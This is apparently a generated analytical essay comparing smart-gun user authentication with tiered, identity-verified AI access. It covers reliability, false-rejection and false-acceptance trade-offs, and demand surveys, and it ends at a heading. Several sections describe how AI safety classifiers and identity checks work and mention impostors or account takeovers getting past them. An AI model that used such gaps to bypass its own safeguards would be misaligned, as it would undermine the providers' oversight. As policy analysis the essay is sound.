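# Why guns that fire only for authorized users did not spread, and what that means for tiered AI access

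## What user-authorized guns and tiered AI access are

A user-authorized gun is a firearm with a built-in device that lets it fire only for approved people. Newspapers usually call it a "smart gun", and some laws use the term "personalized handgun". Inventors, governments and a few companies have tried to sell such guns for about fifty years, but almost nobody owns one.

Tiered AI access is much newer. An AI company checks who its customers are, then gives verified customers capabilities that it refuses to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both do this, so far mostly for cybersecurity, where the skill of finding holes in programs is equally useful for fixing them and for breaking in.

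### What a user-authorized gun is for

*A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), a survey for the US Department of Justice, describes two parts that these guns generally share. An authenticator checks whether the person holding the gun is an approved user, for instance by reading a fingerprint or detecting a radio signal from a ring or watch. If the check succeeds, a small motor or similar device moves a block out of the way so the trigger works. The owner can usually enroll other people too.

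*Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns*, a 2005 report by a National Academy of Engineering committee, gives the fullest account of what the device should prevent. Most discussions start with children who find a loaded handgun at home and fire it. Firearm accidents killed 72 Americans aged 14 or younger in 2001. Another concern is theft. By the committee's figures, thieves took roughly 300,000 guns a year in the United States, slightly more than half of them handguns, and a stolen gun that fires only for its owner is of little use in a robbery. The committee also mentioned suicide, because many people who kill themselves use a gun that belongs to a relative or friend. The device would not stop an owner from shooting himself or anyone else.

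For police officers, the problem is that a suspect can grab their gun in a struggle. Between 1994 and 2003, attackers killed 616 American officers in the line of duty, 50 of them with the officer's own gun. The US government paid for much of the early research with this problem in mind. But the number of officers killed with their own guns had already fallen from about 15 a year in the 1980s to about 5, without any user-authorized gun on the market. The committee attributed the drop partly to holsters that resist grabbing, body armor, better trauma care and training.

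It is unclear how many lives the guns would save overall. The committee cited a literature review from the same year that found too little data to determine how they would affect deaths and injuries. Gun-rights groups object that a gun that checks its user may fail to fire for its owner in an emergency, and that a government may make such guns compulsory.

### What tiered access looks like

Most leading AI models are hosted, meaning they run on the company's computers and customers send them requests over the internet. This lets the company screen both the requests and the model's answers. Much of the screening is done by safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

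Suppose a security researcher who works alone finds what looks like a flaw in a widely used piece of free software and asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to help her confirm that an attacker could exploit it. A classifier blocks the request. She can then apply for Defense Access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). She has to describe her work, and she needs a paid account, a physical passport or other government photo ID, and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If it approves her, she can send the same request with a better chance of getting help. If it turns her down, she can still use the models that everyone else uses and can reapply after seven days.

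Defense Access is a capability tier, a level of access that determines which models a person may use and which requests the company will refuse. Anthropic reserves its two higher tiers for organizations, so the researcher cannot apply for either. Schemes like this, which give verified users fewer refusals in a risky field, are called trusted-access programs.

Tiered AI access considers who the user is as well as what she asks for, because the request alone often doesn't show whether she means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to fix the code could type this, and so could a thief who has copied the code from someone else.

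### False rejection and false acceptance

A front-door lock can fail in two ways. It can refuse someone who is entitled to come in, such as a resident whose key has worn down, which is called a false rejection. It can also make a false acceptance by admitting someone who is not entitled, such as a neighbour whose key has nearly the same shape.

If a locksmith builds a lock to finer tolerances, the neighbour's key stops opening it, but more of the owner's worn keys also fail. Loosening the lock lets both the worn keys and the neighbour's key work again.

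Fingerprint readers have the same problem. The reader scores how closely each touch matches the stored print, and the designer picks the score at which the gun unlocks. Suppose the owner's touches score from 60 to 95, depending on sweat, dirt and the angle of the finger, while strangers' touches score from 10 to 70. With the cut-off at 71, no stranger can unlock the gun, but neither can the owner when she scores 70 or below. With the cut-off at 60, she can always unlock it, but so can strangers who score 60 or above. Any cut-off in between produces some of both errors. A better reader, with less overlap between the two ranges, can reduce both, but with any given reader the designer has to choose between them.

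An ordinary gun sits at one extreme, since it never rejects its owner and accepts everyone else as well.

Engineers express the errors as rates. The National Academy of Engineering divided the number of false rejections, or of false acceptances, by the number of identification attempts. Its committee wanted a false-acceptance rate of 5 percent or lower, and a false-rejection rate that was lower still and as close to zero as possible. It therefore treated refusing the owner as the worse mistake. Even at a 5 percent false-acceptance rate, if each attempt by an unauthorized person were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. But attempts are not independent, because the same child's finger tends to get the same result each time, so the real figure could be much lower for most children and much higher for a few.

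False rejections also add to the failures that guns already have. Greene sorted trigger pulls into four outcomes, according to whether the gun fired and whether it should have. The cases where it should have fired but did not include jams and bad ammunition. Police officers surveyed in the 1990s wanted any increase in these failures from an authenticator to be insignificant.

In tiered access, these errors can occur at the identity check or the classifier. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists blurry photos, unreadable documents and expired IDs among the reasons a check may fail, and each can shut out an honest applicant. As for the classifier, OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Anthropic warns that even verified users may be blocked on work their tier allows.

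False acceptance can also occur in both places. A classifier may let a harmful request through, and an impostor may get past the identity check or take over the account of someone who passed it. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made the point about impostors in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. She compared OpenAI's ID check to a front-door lock and said that relying on it alone gives a false sense of security.

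Tiered access reduces the trade-off between annoying defenders and helping attackers but doesn't remove it. A company with one classifier setting for everybody has to accept more of one to get less of the other. With tiers, it can keep the classifier strict for strangers and relax it for customers it has checked. How well this works depends on the identity check, which also makes errors.

### Fail locked and fail unlocked

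An authenticator can also stop working because a battery dies or a part breaks. If the device then refuses everyone, it fails locked, as a bank vault does in a power cut. If it admits everyone, it fails unlocked, as fire codes generally require of electrically locked exit doors.

Whether a gun should lock or unlock when its user-recognition system fails depends on the owner. The National Academy of Engineering committee held that a police officer's gun should fail unlocked, so that the officer can still shoot. A homeowner with children might want the gun to fail locked, while one without children might prefer the opposite. The committee also asked that any attempt to defeat or destroy the authenticator permanently disable the gun. The two requirements are in tension for a police gun, which would have to keep firing when its battery runs out but stop working permanently when a thief deliberately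 breaks the electronics.

AI companies have mostly chosen a middle course, in which a user who fails a check is denied the higher tier but keeps the ordinary service. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer whom OpenAI does not approve keeps the access she already had. The higher tiers themselves tend to lock when a check fails. Anthropic, for example, caps the number of people in an organization who may use its two upper tiers. If an organization on its developer platform exceeds the cap, every team in it loses the special access until the number comes back down.

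### Two chronologies

User-authorized guns:

- 1970s: A conversion called the Magna-Trigger lets a revolver fire only in a hand that wears a magnetic ring.
- 1996: Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, finds no acceptable smart-gun technology for police.
- 2000: Smith & Wesson, a large American gun maker, signs an agreement with the Clinton administration that includes work on user-authorized handguns.
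- 2002: New Jersey passes a law that will allow dealers to sell only user-authorized handguns, starting three years after the state finds such guns on the market.
- 2014: Shops in California and Maryland drop plans to sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that unlocks in the presence of a special watch.
- 2023: Biofire, a Colorado company, launches a pistol that unlocks by fingerprint or face.

Tiered AI access:

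- April 2025: OpenAI introduces a check of government ID that unlocks its advanced models for organizations, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).
- February 2026: OpenAI starts a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber.
- April 2026: Anthropic begins to ask some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.
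- August 2026: OpenAI divides Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, into a Blue and a Red tier.
- September 2026: OpenAI keeps the strongest cyber tools of its Astra model for a limited group of testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.
- October 2026: Anthropic replaces its single level of verified cyber access with three tiers.

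### The question

People who have followed the history of user-authorized guns blame their failure on several causes. Early prototypes were unreliable, and it was never clear that many people wanted to buy one. Gun owners punished companies that showed interest, and under New Jersey's law the first successful product would have triggered a mandate for every buyer in the state. Commentators weigh these causes differently, and some of the causes reinforced each other. The question here is which of them are also present when AI companies check identities and sort customers into tiers. Because this is an argument by analogy, each cause needs its own test.

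A gun's owner often keeps it for decades, and the maker has no say in who uses it after the sale. A company that hosts an AI model chooses the approved users, can change the safeguards overnight, and can take access back. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Guns also have to identify their users much faster. The engineers' committee wanted a gun to do this within a quarter of a second, because a person under attack may have no longer than that. The researcher whose request Claude blocked can usually wait two days for an answer, though a company in the middle of a break-in may not be able to. Open-weight models are more like guns, because anyone can download the files and run the model on their own machine. Once a company has published those files, it has about as much control over them as a gun maker has over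 a pistol it has sold.

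## How a gun recognizes its user, and how reliably

A gun that fires only for authorized users has to identify the person holding it in a fraction of a second, possibly in the dark and with a wet or dirty hand on the grip. Some designs detect an object the owner wears, such as a ring or a watch, while others measure the owner's body, usually a fingerprint, a grip or a face. An object gives a clear signal, but the owner can lose it and somebody else can wear it. A body feature can't be lost in the same way, but it may be hard for a sensor to read.

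### Rings and watches

The Magna-Trigger, the revolver conversion from the 1970s, is the simplest design. A block inside the gun keeps the trigger from working, and the owner wears a ring with a magnet in it. The magnet moves the block aside when the ringed hand closes around the grip, and the block moves back when the hand lets go. The conversion has no battery that could run out, but it can't tell one magnetic ring from another.

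*"Smart Gun" Technology Update* (Wirsbinski, 2001), a follow-up to Sandia's 1996 study, reports that several small companies sold guns or conversion kits of this kind by 2001. Interchangeable rings might even suit a police force, since an officer could fire a disabled partner's gun, a scenario Wirsbinski describes. But ordinary magnets can interfere with these guns. Greene reports that iGun, a subsidiary of the gun maker Mossberg, started with magnets in 1995 but gave them up because any typical magnet affected its prototypes.

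Radio tokens add a code, which lets the gun tell one ring or watch from another. In the pistol that Colt finished in 2000, squeezing the grip pressed a switch that made the gun send out a signal, and a wristband returned a code. If the code matched one of up to four stored in the gun, a tiny motor moved a block out of the trigger's path.

iGun's M-2000 shotgun does much the same with a ring that needs no battery, because it draws power from the gun's own signal. The ring has to be within two inches of the stock and must return two correct codes. Since it sits on the hand that holds the gun, the gun locks as soon as someone pulls it away. iGun expects the gun's battery to last ten years, and a beep warns the owner about a year before it runs out. The gun fails locked.

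The Armatix iP1 requires a PIN as well as a radio signal. The owner types the five-digit PIN into a watch and chooses how long the pistol stays usable, from one to eight hours. During that time the pistol unlocks whenever the watch is within range. Greene gives the range as 15 inches, while New Jersey's attorney general put it at 10 in a 2014 report. Both the pistol and the watch run on batteries, and the pistol fires only if it receives the watch's signal, so it should not fire if either battery dies.

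Because the iP1 pistol recognizes the watch rather than the hand, anyone can fire it as long as the watch is in range, as New Jersey's attorney general pointed out. The watch may well be in range when two people are wrestling over the gun. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Personalized Handguns* (2001) had defined such guns as ones that only the owner and authorized users can fire, a definition the iP1 doesn't quite meet.

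FN Manufacturing, a subsidiary of the Belgian gun maker FN Herstal, reversed the usual design. Once its prototype pistol had recognized the owner's ring, it stayed ready to fire, even back in the holster, and locked only if somebody then gripped it without the ring. If the battery died after the owner's last use, the pistol would presumably still fire, which is closer to what police want.

Designers of token-based guns have to choose how far the signal should reach. If it reaches too far, a thief can fire the gun while standing near the owner, but if the range is too short, the gun may not detect the owner's ring. Tokens also get lost. The National Academy of Engineering committee found that developers and potential police users considered this problem insurmountable, and the committee favored a radio tag under the skin of the wrist or hand. FN looked into implants in 2004 but chose a ring,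 partly because it thought users would accept a ring more readily.

### Fingerprints, grips and faces

The Intelligun, a fingerprint lock that Kodiak Industries of Utah built for a common type of .45 pistol, switches on when someone squeezes the grip. A sensor under the middle finger reads the print and compares it with the stored prints of authorized users. If one matches, the pistol unlocks and stays unlocked until the user lets go. Kodiak expected the battery to last about a year between charges. If the battery is dead, the pistol is locked, but the owner can override the lock with a key.

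After three attempts by a stranger, the Intelligun enters a high-security mode, and the owner has to complete a sequence of steps to make it work again. This would slow down a thief, but an owner whose child had played with the gun in the afternoon might find it locked at night.

Safe Gun Technology, a company in Georgia, put a similar reader on a shotgun. A warning light flashes when the battery has enough power left for 20 to 30 unlockings. The gun locks when the battery runs out, but the owner can clip on an ordinary 9-volt battery to get it working. According to the Boise Gun Club's history of these guns, neither the shotgun nor the Intelligun reached production.

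Dirt, blood and gloves interfere with fingerprint recognition. Smith & Wesson gave up on it in the late 1990s because it could not get reliable readings. The National Academy of Engineering scored each technology from 1 to 5 for police use, and fingerprints got a 1 for coping with dirt. Home use is less demanding. The committee saw little reason for a gun kept at home to work through gloves, and wanted it not to.

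The New Jersey Institute of Technology tried to identify people by how they squeeze a pistol, an idea that came out of handwriting research at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Sensors in the grip turn pressure into voltage, and software compares the shape of the hand and the pattern of pressure during the first half-second of the trigger pull with those of authorized users. *A Smart Shooter?* (Cross, 2005) described the institute as close to perfecting the first commercially viable smart gun. But according to Greene, the prototypes from that period could not lock and only showed a light to indicate whether they had recognized the user.

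The lock the institute later added drained a 9-volt battery in about ten shots. A replacement lock with a spring made of a shape-changing alloy lasted more than a hundred shots.

Biofire's pistol, which went on sale after all of the official assessments, has a fingerprint reader in the grip and an infrared camera at the back that scans the face of the person aiming. Either one can unlock the gun, which then stays unlocked while the hand is on the grip. The trigger is electronic, so the pistol can't fire with a dead battery.

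A gun that unlocks when either of two sensors recognizes the user will fail its owner less often but admit strangers more often. Suppose the fingerprint reader and the camera each fail to recognize the owner 1 time in 20. If these errors are unrelated, both fail only 1 time in 400. But if each sensor also wrongly accepts 1 stranger in 100, the pair accepts nearly 2 in 100. In a real fight the errors may well be related, because the same struggle can smear a finger and turn a face away from the camera.

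### What police and engineers asked for

Sandia began its work in 1994 by asking police officers what they would need, and received more than 300 completed surveys. When officers described their worries in their own words, reliability came up almost three times as often as any other concern. The researchers then turned the answers into engineering requirements and compared the available technologies against them.

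Weiss's *Smart Gun Technology Project, Final Report* (1996) covered 14 technologies in demonstration models and concluded that none was perfect. It also called the officers' requirements very idealistic. The best grade any device received was a B, and the four highest-ranked devices all used radio, according to *"Smart" Guns* (2000) by NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, which opposes making such guns compulsory.

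The National Academy of Engineering drew on Sandia's list in 2005. In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, published its own requirements for police pistols as *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016). The main demands were:

| | Sandia 1996, reprinted by Wirsbinski | National Academy of Engineering, 2005 | National Institute of Justice, 2016 |
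|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Lock works 99.9% of the time | Gun fires 500 to 1,000 rounds between failures | Gun fails at most once in 2,000 rounds |
| False rejection | 0% | Near 0%, and lower than false acceptance | Lock must not stop the officer from firing |
| False acceptance | Under 5% | 5% or lower | Pistol disabled for all unauthorized people |
| Speed | Under 0.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds or less | As fast as the same pistol without a lock |
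| Gloves | Must work | Must work for police, not for homeowners | Must work |
| If the lock breaks | Gun must fire | Police gun fires; homeowner chooses | Gun must fire |

Sandia's figures are not fully consistent, since a lock that works 99.9 percent of the time will occasionally lock out its owner. Sandia also wanted the technology to add less than $60 to the price of a gun, but Colt, according to NRA-ILA, estimated $300 to $400.

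The National Academy of Engineering also rated how close each design was to being a product, on a scale from step 1, where the basic principles have been observed, to step 9, where the finished system has worked in actual use. Grip recognition and a Smith & Wesson method that reads the skin with light were at step 4 at best. Implantable tags were at 7 or 8 because medical uses had driven their development, but the reader that had to fit inside the gun was at 5.

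The committee estimated that redesigning a conventional pistol takes about three years and $3 million to $4 million, and thought that developing a user-authorized one could take 5 to 10 years and about $30 million. Most of the work up to then had depended on federal money, and the committee expected it to stop when that funding ended.

Greene's review in 2013 was more hopeful. He placed the iP1, the Intelligun and iGun's shotgun in his most mature group, which covered advanced prototypes and designs ready for production. But he did not physically test the guns, and he noted that nobody had published data on the reliability of a whole gun of this kind.

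The 2016 specifications describe the kind of tests that could supply such data. Six pistols each fire 10,000 rounds, partly with gloves, partly one-handed and partly straight from the holster. Other pistols must fire a day after exposure to salt water, after 90 minutes of blowing sand and dust, and at 28 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. If a pistol's lock is vulnerable to radio interference, the pistol must detect any attempt to jam it and still let the officer fire. This protects an officer from a criminal with a jammer, but it could also let a thief fire a stolen pistol by jamming it.

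The NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, was unimpressed by the exercise, judging by the title of its *Much Ado about Nearly Nothing in the End* (2016). An ordinary fingerprint reader cannot be a police pistol's only authenticator, because the pistol must also work for an officer wearing gloves.

### What the tests found

FN's pistol has one of the best-documented tests. By 2006, three prototypes had fired a total of 1,500 rounds, and the recognition system had completed 150 checks without an error. FN's goal was to recognize an authorized user at least 99.95 percent of the time. Greene reports that the results met this goal, but 150 checks are too few to show it. A lock that makes an average of one error per 100 checks would still get through 150 in a row about 22 percent of the time. FN would need roughly 6,000 checks without an error to be 95 percent confident that the system met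 its goal.

The rest of the mechanism did worse. After 600 rounds, one prototype began to fire for an unauthorized tester because a loose screw had lodged in the part that disconnects the trigger. The authenticator still worked correctly but could no longer lock the gun. FN also found that a hard blow to the side could override the lock, and that the pistol behaved erratically if the user moved too fast. Recognition took more than 0.6 seconds, over twice as long as Sandia had asked for.

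Colt's prototypes did not get as far. One was damaged beyond repair in test firing because parts of its lock were not yet made of hardened metal. Smith & Wesson delivered two of the 50 prototypes it had planned.

iGun had better results. Its shotgun passed a 3,000-round torture test, and the only failure in the company's own later tests came from mud in the ordinary mechanism, which could have stopped any shotgun. A shotgun has much more room for electronics than a pistol, however. The National Academy of Engineering committee also noticed that iGun told owners to return the gun to the factory if it got soaked or took an unusual knock, and concluded that the system was not robust enough for a handgun.

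American City & County's *Smart Guns Stall* describes an early test at the New Jersey Institute of Technology in which six marksmen fired five shots each, two of them in gloves. The project's leader later reported 90 percent reliability with 20 sensors, according to the same magazine's *Smart Gun Can Stay Muzzled*. After further work, the institute reported that the system recognized authorized users about 97 percent of the time and rejected 98 percent of unauthorized ones. The pool of people was small, and Greene thought independent research with a more representative group was needed. Even if the figures hold up, a pistol that fails to recognize its owner about 3 times in 100 falls far short of what police had asked for.

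Tests of the iP1 gave conflicting results. At a Maryland police laboratory in 2013, one pistol fired its first 20 rounds without a malfunction, although the testers had some trouble pairing it with the watch. Three others met California's standard, which allows up to six malfunctions in 600 rounds. But in 2014, reviewers for *America's 1st Freedom*, a National Rifle Association magazine, could not fire a full ten-round magazine without a failure. They also found that pairing the pistol with its watch took 20 minutes and a professional's help, and that the pistol then took 12 seconds to start up.

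The magazine's publisher had campaigned against compulsory smart guns, so its reviewers were not neutral, but that doesn't mean the misfires didn't happen. The official tests were also quite forgiving, since California would pass a gun that failed once in 100 shots. It is unclear how many of the misfires were related to the watch, because the iP1 fires .22 rimfire ammunition, which tends to misfire more often than the ammunition police use.

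In 2017 a security researcher who calls himself Plore showed that he could fire the Armatix iP1 without its watch, using about $15 worth of parts. Armatix had told Greene's team that getting past the lock would require re-engineering and rebuilding the pistol's slide. Plore also showed that he could stop the pistol from firing for its owner. Sandia had wanted a lock that a thief could not defeat within a minute or with readily available tools, and the iP1 fell short. The lock might still stop a six-year-old from firing the pistol, which is what many buyers would want it for.

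In January 2022, a 9 mm pistol made by LodeStar, an American startup, malfunctioned during a demonstration for investors in Idaho. One failure by a prototype is weak evidence of how often a finished product would fail, but it gave skeptics a new example of the problem they had warned about.

### How a lock adds to a gun's failures

A gun with a lock fires only if both the gun and the lock work. Suppose, for illustration, that a pistol fires 999 times out of 1,000 and that its lock accepts the owner 99 times out of 100. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the chance that the pistol fires for its owner is 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989. Adding a lock that works 99 percent of the time therefore raises the number of failures per 1,000 attempts from 1 to about 11.

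The same calculation, with the same pistol and the figures that developers reported or hoped for, gives:

| Share of the owner's attempts that the lock accepts | Source of the figure | Failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | | 1 |
| 97% | New Jersey Institute of Technology's reported result | 31 |
| 99% | Safe Gun Technology's target | 11 |
| 99.9% | Sandia's requirement | 2 |
| 99.95% | FN's goal | 1.5 |
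| 99.99% | Kodiak's expectation for the Intelligun | 1.1 |

Adding a lock makes a gun noticeably less reliable unless the lock is about as reliable as the gun itself. Even a lock that met Sandia's requirement of 99.9 percent reliability would double this pistol's failures.

The elevenfold figure is based on a new check for every shot, which overstates the added risk for many designs. The Intelligun checks the user once, when the hand closes on the grip. If the owner needs five shots, the chance that at least one fails is about 5 in 1,000 without a lock. With a lock that fails to recognize her 1 time in 100 when she picks up the gun, the chance is about 15 in 1,000, three times as high. The lock's failures would be more serious, though, because they come before the first shot.

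She might also be able to let go and try again, which would take about a second. If the errors were random, the lock would refuse her twice in a row only 1 time in 10,000. The real chance is probably higher, because a wet finger is usually still wet a second later.

### When the lock is worth having

A lock that recognizes the gun's user adds one risk to the owner's household and reduces another. The added risk is the chance that she will need the gun, multiplied by the extra chance that it fails because of the lock. The reduction is the chance that an unauthorized person will try to use the gun, multiplied by the share of those attempts that the lock stops. If the two kinds of incident are equally bad, the lock makes her household safer when the reduction is larger than the added risk.

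Suppose a woman who lives alone has been threatened by a violent former partner and has a 1 in 50 chance of needing her gun in a given year. If the lock adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the gun fails, it adds a yearly risk of 200 in a million that the gun fails when she needs it. If the chance of someone else using the gun is 1 in 20,000 a year and the lock stops 80 percent of such attempts, it removes a yearly risk of 40 in a million. Under these assumptions, the lock adds five times as much danger as it removes.

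Her brother has two teenagers and lives on a quiet street. He puts his chance of needing a gun at 1 in 2,000 a year, so the same lock adds a danger of 5 in a million. If the chance of unauthorized use in his house is 1 in 5,000, the lock lowers it by 160 in a million, which is 32 times the danger it adds.

These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can disagree about the same product without either being careless or irrational. The woman should want the lock only if it adds fewer than 2 failures in 1,000, while her brother would benefit from it even if it failed nearly a third of the time. A police officer's situation is much more like the woman's, which is one reason a standard written for police may be needlessly strict for some families.

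The two kinds of incident may not be equally bad. An attacker may run away at the sight of a gun even if it would not have fired. A parent may regard a child's death as worse than her own, which would favor the lock.

Instead of buying a gun that recognizes its user, an owner could keep an ordinary pistol in a quick-access safe. Wirsbinski thought such a safe might be better for officers' homes than a gun with a built-in combination or key lock, because it is likely to be more reliable and, if properly mounted, also gives some protection against theft. The safe gives no protection once the gun is out of it, but it may be most of what a family worried mainly about children needs.

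The gun maker Beretta, quoted by NRA-ILA, raised another objection. It feared that owners would believe their guns were childproof and leave them loaded within reach, which might increase fatal accidents. In that case, the lock would lead to more unauthorized attempts to fire the gun. If it stopped 80 percent of them, attempts would have to rise more than fivefold to leave the family worse off, but if it stopped only half, they would just have to more than double.

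The law-review article *Smart Guns/Foolish Legislators* extends this worry to the country's roughly 250 million ordinary guns, which people might also handle carelessly once they get used to guns that prevent accidents. Neither Beretta nor the article could cite evidence of such carelessness, because almost nobody had owned a smart gun long enough to pick up bad habits.

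## Who wanted to buy one

User-authorized guns were barely on sale for most of their history, so the evidence about demand comes mainly from surveys. The two best-known surveys seem to contradict each other. In a 2013 poll for the gun industry, 14 percent of Americans said they were likely to buy such a gun. In a university survey published in January 2016, 59 percent said they would be willing to buy one.

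### What people told pollsters

For the 2013 poll, the NSSF hired McKeon & Associates, which asked more than 1,200 adults how likely they would be to buy "a gun with smart gun technology" that fired only for specific authorized users. The NSSF reported that 14 percent were very or somewhat likely to buy one, and that 74 percent were unlikely to or ruled it out. After the pollsters explained that such a gun would identify its user by biometrics or radio and would depend on a battery, 74 percent expected it to be unreliable. Only a fifth of respondents were familiar with efforts to develop these guns, so most were judging a product they knew little about beyond that description.

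The sample probably contained too many gun owners. Among owners, 84 percent doubted the guns' reliability, compared with 60 percent of non-owners. The overall figure of 74 percent is possible only if owners made up more than half of the sample, but about a third of American adults own a gun. If owners had made up a third of the sample, the overall figure would have been about 68 percent, still a large majority.

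In the 2016 survey, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Northeastern universities questioned a nationally representative online sample of 3,949 adults. According to The Trace (2016), a news site that covers gun violence, they asked how willing people would be, if they were buying a new handgun, to choose "a childproof gun that fires only for authorized users". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016), 59 percent were willing, 18 percent unwilling and 23 percent undecided. Among gun owners, 43 percent were willing, 24 percent unwilling and 33 percent undecided.

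People with children at home were more interested than people without, and most conservatives were willing. People who owned several types of guns were the least interested, with 35.5 percent willing. *Technologies of Violence*, a 2025 article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that some owners have a great many guns. The people most likely to buy another gun may therefore be the ones who least want this kind.

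Johns Hopkins researchers also surveyed 1,444 gun owners online in 2016 and published the results in 2019. About 80 percent thought sellers should offer guns with the technology, but less than a fifth were likely to buy one, according to KUNC (2019), a public radio station in Colorado. Cohen (2026), a legal paper on smart-gun policy, gives the figure as 19 percent for a gun whose safety features added $300 to the price. Only 5 percent were very likely to buy one, according to the NSSF (2019).

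Two commercial polls found more interest in smart guns. In January 2015 the polling firm Penn Schoen Berland surveyed 800 adults and asked those with a gun at home whether they would consider swapping it for a smart gun. PSB's *Smart Gun Poll* (2015) found that 40 percent would. In 2023 the company Premise reported that 60 percent of gun owners were interested in buying a smart gun, but Cohen notes that it did not test whether the price would change their minds.

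| Survey | Who answered | The offer | Price in the question | Interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSSF, 2013 | More than 1,200 adults | Buy a gun with "smart gun technology" | No | 14% |
| PSB, 2015 | Gun households among 800 adults | Swap current guns for "new, safer" ones | No | 40% |
| Johns Hopkins and others, published 2016 | 3,949 adults | Choose a "childproof" gun if buying a handgun | No | 59% (gun owners: 43%) |
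| Johns Hopkins, published 2019 | 1,444 gun owners | Buy a personalized gun | $300 extra | 19% |
| Premise, 2023 | Gun owners | Buy a smart gun | No | 60% |

### Why the answers differ

The NSSF accused the Johns Hopkins researchers of having a gun-control agenda, and the researchers pointed out that the gun industry had paid for the NSSF's poll. But sponsorship can't explain all of the difference between poll results, because Johns Hopkins researchers asked gun owners about their interest in these guns with two different questions and got 43 percent with one and 19 percent with the other.

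The question that got 59 percent assumed that the person was already buying a handgun. A woman who would never own a gun could truthfully answer that she would want a childproof one if she did buy a gun, and also tell the NSSF's pollsters that she was unlikely to buy a smart gun, because she was unlikely to buy any gun. Since most Americans don't own a gun, this difference alone could account for much of the gap between 14 and 59 percent.

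The word "childproof" also implies that the device works, which many gun owners doubt. The NSSF's pollsters mentioned a battery instead. If they did so before asking about buying, the order in which the NSSF reported the answers, people would have been thinking of a dead battery when they answered. Penn Schoen Berland called the guns safer and asked about a swap, which sounds as though the new gun would be free.

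Even the 2019 study probably overestimated demand. It acknowledged, as the NSSF pointed out, that $300 was well below the expected extra cost. Biofire's pistol starts at $1,499, and Cohen puts the price of a typical handgun at $400 to $800, so the real difference is about $700 to $1,100.

People can also say yes to a pollster without giving anything up. In a shop, they would see the price, compare the pistol with others and perhaps decide to keep the one they have. The *Texas Law Review* article cites electric cars as a reason to hope that attitudes can change, because the share of Americans interested in buying one rose from 31 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2020. But electric cars made up only about 2 percent of new cars sold in the United States in 2020, so the example also shows that interest can far exceed sales.

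A company could still make money from a small minority of gun owners, as the article argues. It puts the firearms industry at $10 billion a year. One percent of that would be $100 million, or about 67,000 Biofire pistols at the lowest price.

It is less clear how much those sales would improve safety. Cassandra Crifasi, who co-wrote the 2019 study, told KUNC that the owners likely to buy already tended to store their guns safely. A lock on the gun adds less protection when the gun is already kept in a safe. Some gun-control advocates also worry that the technology would persuade people without guns to buy one.

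### Reasons not to buy

Price is an obvious obstacle. In a shareholder report that the NSSF quotes, the gun maker Ruger wrote that adding $100 to the price of a popular gun can kill its sales. Ruger doesn't sell user-authorized guns, so it isn't a neutral source, but Biofire's gun costs at least $700 more than a typical handgun.

Crifasi told the business radio program Marketplace (2019) that the other main concern was whether the technology would work. She connected this concern to a change in why people own guns. Forty years earlier most owners were hunters, but by 2019 the main reason was defense against other people. A gun that fails to fire is more dangerous for someone facing an intruder, who may be killed, than for a hunter. In a 2023 survey that Cohen cites, 72 percent of gun owners named protection as a major reason for owning a gun.

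Many of these owners want a gun they can carry, but Biofire's is large. It weighs 2.6 pounds empty, while a Glock 19, a common pistol, weighs 1.9 pounds with a loaded magazine and is more than an inch shorter. Biofire doesn't sell a holster. An owner who wants protection both at home and away from home would need a second gun.

A safe may be the strongest competitor to a smart gun. Cohen estimates that a basic one costs $150 to $500, so an ordinary pistol and a safe together cost about $200 to $950 less than Biofire's pistol. A safe also works with guns the owner already has, and several adults can share it.

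The electronics that inventors struggled to fit into a pistol are easier to put in a safe, which has more room and doesn't have to survive recoil. Freel (2026), in *Hornady's Night Guard Biometric Safe Unlocks Using the Veins in Your Hand*, describes a compact safe that reads the vein pattern of the owner's hand quickly, in the dark, and without a button press. Such a safe may also fail to recognize its owner, but someone who hears a noise downstairs can open it before she meets an intruder, and the gun she takes out works like any other.

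A safe takes time to open. Anestis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Firearm Storage Practices in the US, 2022*, surveyed more than 2,000 gun owners and found that worry about getting to the gun fast enough was a main reason for not locking it up. A gun that unlocks in the hand is meant for people with this worry, but in the Johns Hopkins study, owners who already locked up their guns were more likely to want one.

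The buyer of a smart gun may still need a safe. Maryland requires owners to store guns securely, and Biofire envisions owners leaving its pistol out in the open. The state's Handgun Roster Board, which decides which handguns dealers may sell there, was unsure whether this would meet the storage requirement.

Some owners doubt that they need any safety device. The *Texas Law Review* article quotes a saying among them that safety is "between the ears", meaning that it depends on how the owner behaves. The NSSF has some evidence for this view, since fatal gun accidents fell by 47 percent between 1998 and 2018 with almost no smart guns in use. The article replies that owners may misjudge how safely they store their guns. Owners who think accidents happen only to careless people have little reason to pay extra to prevent one.

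Some people also fear that electronics would let someone track a gun or shut it down remotely. Biofire says that no one, including a government, can remotely deactivate its pistol, because it doesn't connect to the internet or to wireless networks when it is away from its charging dock. The company also says that fingerprint and face data stay on the gun, encrypted. Cohen points out that these claims are hard to verify without independent reviews. LodeStar can't give quite the same assurance because its pistol uses Bluetooth.

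### Why the police did not go first

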